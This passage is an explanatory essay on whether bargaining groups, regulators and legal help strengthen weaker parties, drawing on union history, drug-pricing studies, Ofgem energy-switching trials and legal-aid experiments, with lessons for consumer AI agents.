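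The law seems to have been essential. Almost all the growth in union membership came in two short periods, after Congress protected union organising in 1935 and during the Second World War, when the government promoted unions at firms with defence contracts. The states most affected had had more strikes than others since at least 1914, but those strikes generally failed. During the Korean War, many of the same states received defence contracts again, but without pro-union conditions. In states that received more of this spending, membership did not grow more, and inequality did not fall more, than in other states.

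The wartime rules also dealt with Olson's problem of people letting others pay. Unions could automatically enrol new workers at defence contractors and deduct dues from their wages. Some workers may not have known they were members.

Much of the gain seems to have come from high earners and business owners. Using the 1935 law and the wartime contracts, Farber and colleagues estimate that ten extra percentage points of union membership cut the richest tenth's share of a state's income by 6.2 points and raised workers' share by 3.3 points. They found no sign that unions reduced states' average income. Customers may have paid for part of the gain through higher prices, which income data can't show. Farber and colleagues urge "extreme caution" in applying results from such an unusual period to other times.

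They call for more research on unions in light of evidence that many employers have the power to set wages. In theory, a union can do something in such cases that a worker's own agent can't. Suppose a warehouse is the only large employer in town. Its 100 workers earn $20 an hour, and each produces $30 worth of work an hour. To attract ten more, it would have to raise everyone's pay to $21. The ten new workers would add $310 an hour to its wage bill, or $31 each, so it doesn't hire them.

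If a union contract sets everyone's pay at $21, the next ten workers cost only $21 each, and the warehouse hires them. Pay and employment both rise, while the warehouse's margin falls only from $1,000 to $990 an hour. An agent looking for a better job for one worker would find none, because there is no other large employer. However, a union that pushed the wage above $30 would make every job unprofitable.

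### Drug discounts and the ability to refuse

Buying groups usually promise their members a discount based on the group's size. In *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, Ellison and Snyder (2010) tested whether size is enough to get a discount, using U.S. wholesale prices for 132 antibiotics from 1992 to 1996.

A drugstore chain buys far more than an independent store, but neither can choose which patented drugs to sell, because a store has to supply the one a customer is prescribed or lose the sale. A hospital has more choice because it can keep a list of approved drugs, leave a drug off if the maker won't cut the price, and have its doctors prescribe something similar.

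| Type of antibiotic | Chains' discount compared with independent drugstores | Hospitals' discount compared with all drugstores |
|---|---|---|
| Brand with no generic version | none | 7% |
| Brand with generic rivals | 0.3% | 28% |
| Generic with one maker | 1.7% | 14% |
| Generic with several makers | none | 13% |

(Ellison and Snyder quote slightly higher figures for hospitals, up to 33%, because they read percentages directly from differences in logarithms.)

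Size alone won chains a discount of less than 2%, and nothing against a maker with no competitors. Hospitals did much better, probably because they could refuse to buy, but Ellison and Snyder didn't know how large the hospitals were. Hospitals also got a 13% discount on generics with several makers, even though drugstores could choose between those makers too, so something other than the ability to refuse must account for part of the hospitals' advantage. The data leave out secret rebates, which hospitals were more likely to get, so their true discounts may have been larger.

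Evidence from other markets also suggests that buyers' bargaining power depends on their ability to switch suppliers. Ellison and Snyder cite a British grocery inquiry, which found that large retailers got discounts on store-brand goods, where they could easily change supplier, but not on suppliers' own brands. They also cite research on US hospital services, which found that insurers gained more from being able to send patients to cheaper hospitals than from being large.

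This is a problem for the idea of pooling a million shoppers through their agents. If each shopper insists on a particular phone, the group is in the same position as the drugstore chain. To get a discount like the hospital's, members would have to let their agents buy a different phone. Ellison and Snyder give a similar warning about US states that buy medicines jointly, and note that patients may dislike having less choice.

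### Whether buyers pass on their discounts

A hospital's discount from drugmakers doesn't necessarily reach patients. According to Ellison and Snyder, earlier studies generally found that restrictive drug lists reduced spending on drugs but not on healthcare overall, because patients used more of other kinds of care. They also cite a study with a more hopeful result, in which large cable television operators charged subscribers less, possibly because the operators paid less for programmes.

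*Do Middlemen Raise Drug Costs?* (Che, 2025) examines the conflict in the US prescription drug market. Insurers use large middlemen, called pharmacy benefit managers, to negotiate rebates from drugmakers. A middleman's size can help it bargain with drugmakers, but may also give it less reason to act in consumers' interest. Rebates may also lead drugmakers to raise their list prices.

Suppose a drug costs $100 and the patient pays 20%, so the patient pays $20 and the insurer $80. The drugmaker then raises the list price to $150 and gives a $60 rebate. The middleman keeps $10 of it and passes $50 to the insurer.

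| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patient pays | $20 | $30 |
| Insurer pays, after the rebate | $80 | $70 |
| Middleman keeps | $0 | $10 |
| Drugmaker receives | $100 | $90 |

The middleman has got the drugmaker to accept $10 less and can advertise a 40% rebate, but the patient pays 50% more. The insurer might use its saving to cut premiums, which would spread the benefit across all its customers at the expense of those who need the drug.

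An agent company that collected rebates from shops could do the same to its users. They would need to compare their final price with what people without the agent paid, rather than trust the advertised discount.

### Letters about energy bills

About half of British households were on their energy supplier's default tariff in 2019. They could usually have paid less by switching, but many thought it was too much trouble. The energy regulator, Ofgem (2019), ran five randomised trials with people who had been on a default tariff for at least three years.

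Customers in these trials got three letters that told them how much they could save and offered an exclusive tariff for a limited time. They could switch online or by phoning Energyhelpline, an independent comparison service. The supplier had already sent Energyhelpline each customer's tariff and energy use, so customers had to give only their name and postcode.

| Trial | Switched after letters with an exclusive tariff | Switched after letters without one | Switched without letters |
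|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26.9% | – | 2.6% |
| Second | 24% | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| Third | 29.5% | 24.5% | 4.5% |
| Exclusive tariff from a smaller supplier | 19% | – | 4% |
| New letters to people who hadn't switched in the first trial | 14% | – | 2% |

These are large effects for three letters. Ofgem reports that people who switched in the third trial saved an average of £263. Since the letters raised switching by 25 percentage points, that works out at about £66 per household that received them, including those that did not switch.

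The letters worked mostly by making it easier to switch. Customers could usually have found a cheaper tariff than the exclusive one, yet about 70% of people who switched in the second trial chose the exclusive one. Many cared more about an easy switch they could trust than about getting the biggest saving. Ofgem reported that at least two-thirds of people who switched through Energyhelpline did so by phone, and that almost a quarter of those in the first trial were over 75. An agent that works only through an app could miss many of these customers.

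Trust also depended on who sent the letter. In the first trial, 26.9% of customers switched when their own supplier wrote to them, compared with 15% when Ofgem did. Customers were more likely to open a letter from their supplier, and some were surprised that the company was telling them how to leave. A new company offering AI agents might find it harder to persuade customers than either did.

Suppliers took part because Ofgem had the legal power to make them, but the scheme still depended on their records. In the second trial, the supplier sent wrong energy-use figures for 19,276 customers, and Ofgem had to leave them out of the results. An agent that relied on the same records would have promised those customers the wrong savings.

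Utility Week reports that Ofgem followed about 49,000 customers from the first trial for 17 months. Of those who had switched during the trial, 63% switched again, 30 percentage points more than the rest. People who respond to one offer are probably more likely to respond to the next, so this doesn't prove that the letters created a habit.

The savings came out of the original suppliers' income from customers on expensive tariffs. The suppliers may have recovered some of that income by charging other customers more, as in the earlier subscription example, but the trials didn't test this.

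Most people who got the letters still didn't switch. The government's cap on default tariffs, which took effect in January 2019, limited prices for all of these customers without their having to do anything. An agent with permission to switch automatically might come closer to this, but only for people who signed up for it.

### When comparison sites raise prices

Comparison services can make switching easier, but they also have to earn money. Energyhelpline's website showed customers only the tariffs it could switch them to directly, unless they chose to see the whole market. A customer who didn't notice this option could miss a cheaper deal.

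Sellers usually pay comparison sites a fee for each sale. Suppose a policy costs an insurer £200 to provide, and a site charges the insurer £40 for each customer it sends. If competition keeps profits near zero, the insurer charges £240 through the site and £200 to people who buy direct.

Now suppose the site's contract forbids the insurer to charge less anywhere else. If half its customers come through the site, the insurer charges everyone £220, and people who never used the site pay £20 towards its fees. The site also has little reason to keep its fee low, because customers can't avoid an increase by buying direct. If the fee rises to £60, the price rises to £230 for everyone.

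Customers may still be better off than they would be with no comparison site. If, without one, few people compared policies and insurers charged £260 as a result, paying £230 would be an improvement. Customers therefore gain if comparison reduces insurers' profits by more than the fee.

In 2020, the UK's competition regulator fined ComparetheMarket £17.9 million over clauses that stopped home insurers from offering lower prices on rival sites. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2022 because it wasn't convinced the clauses had harmed competition. Companies that earn commission through AI agents could want similar clauses. Banning such clauses would at least let sellers offer lower prices through agents that charge them less.

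### Lawyers for divorces and evictions

Legal help gives people skill, but randomised trials of it have had very different results. *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers* (Greiner, Degnan and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which 311 low-income people seeking a divorce were randomly assigned either access to a free lawyer or minimal help. Three years later, 46% of those with access to a lawyer had ended their marriages in the proper court, compared with 9% of the others.

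These were simple cases that left the courts little or nothing to decide. Through interviews and archives, Greiner and colleagues found that people without lawyers struggled with waiting periods, short opening hours and paperwork that sometimes required a photocopier or even a typewriter. The lawyers probably helped because they knew how to get past these obstacles, rather than because they argued well.

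Greiner and a different team found no such effect in a randomized trial with 184 people facing eviction in Massachusetts (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012, *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*). The participants had all asked a legal aid office for help and attended a class or met a lawyer. The office then offered 85 of them, chosen at random, a lawyer for the whole case. It referred the other 99 to a scheme in which a lawyer could help them negotiate on the day of a hearing but couldn't argue for them in court.

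People offered full representation got an average of 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with about 1.7 hours for those offered only basic help. Yet 67% of the first group lost their homes, as did 66% of the second. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. Because everyone got at least basic help, it also can't show whether that help is useless or already enough.

The lawyers mostly used the extra time to seek settlements, which the court encouraged, and filed hardly more motions than the other group did. This may explain the result. Nearly all cases ended in an agreement, and only 7 of the 137 that reached court had a hearing with evidence.

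The same researchers ran a similar trial in a nearby district court, where about two-thirds of the people offered full representation by a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In slides comparing the two trials, Greiner and colleagues describe the lawyers in the district court as "aggressive, confrontational, scary" and those in the housing court as "facilitative, deal-brokering". But the legal aid office in the district court trial also sought out clients and screened them, so it may have picked cases where a lawyer could help more. With only two trials, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered.

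Two older experiments, which Greiner and colleagues describe, support the idea that a court can limit what lawyers achieve. Researchers offered lawyers to young people accused of crimes in two American courts. In one court, the offer cut the share found delinquent from 56% to 40%. In the other, it had no visible effect, apparently because informal procedures let the judges discourage lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights.

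Charities funded the housing court trial, and lawyers volunteered in the divorce trial. Landlords may also bear some of the cost when tenants keep their homes, for example through unpaid rent or a delayed sale.

### What the successes had in common

The largest gains came from helping people do things they were already free to do, such as getting a divorce or changing energy tariff, without having to win an argument. These tasks also suit software agents best, because agents are good at filling in forms and remembering deadlines. But an agent can't use a typewriter or visit an office, so some of the gain would depend on courts accepting documents online.

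Hospitals and energy customers also had alternatives to switch to. But when wholesale gas prices rose sharply in late 2021, deals cheaper than the capped default tariff largely disappeared from the British market, so even an excellent switching agent would have saved customers little.

Legal backing mattered most where the weaker side needed the stronger side's cooperation. Employers defeated strikes for decades before the law made it easier for unions to win recognition. Ofgem could order suppliers to share customers' data. Hospitals didn't need a special law to refuse a drug, because they could do so without the drugmaker's help. By the same reasoning, an agent that recommends a cheaper shop needs less legal protection than one that must log in to its user's account at the expensive shop.

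The eviction trials suggest that AI agents may not win disputes just by putting in more hours. Tenants offered full representation in the housing court got about seven times as many hours of legal help as the others, with no visible improvement in results. An AI agent could provide a thousand times as many hours at little cost, but that wouldn't help if the extra hours went into negotiating the same settlements. It might do more good by recognising the few cases worth fighting and finding a human lawyer for them. AI might also help the many people who never ask a legal aid office for help, an effect these trials couldn't detect.

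Unions are the hardest example to copy. A strike hurts the employer by stopping work. Agents could make organising easier, but they would still need workers willing to strike. If the history of American unions is a guide, easier organising may also achieve little until the law protects it.

### The failures nobody measured

These results probably overstate what a new counterweight can achieve, because researchers can measure an institution only if it lasts long enough to leave records. Gallup began asking about unions just after organising had gained legal protection, so its polls don't cover the decades in which most attempts failed. The price-tracking service PriceZombie closed after Amazon cut off its data, so nobody can measure how much it could have saved shoppers over ten years.

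The people in the legal trials weren't typical either. They had already looked for help, and the tenants had also attended a class or meeting. Someone who ignores every letter from a landlord might gain much more from an agent, or might never use it. Ofgem's trials are more informative about passive people, because customers didn't have to apply to be included. But Ofgem chose people who had spent years on default tariffs, and it ran the trials when savings were large. It could also force suppliers to help, whereas a voluntary scheme might have ended when the first supplier refused.

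Researchers studying AI agents could avoid some of this bias by listing new services when they launch and following all of them, including those that close. They would need to record why any service failed, since an agent that customers didn't want offers a different lesson from one that companies blocked.
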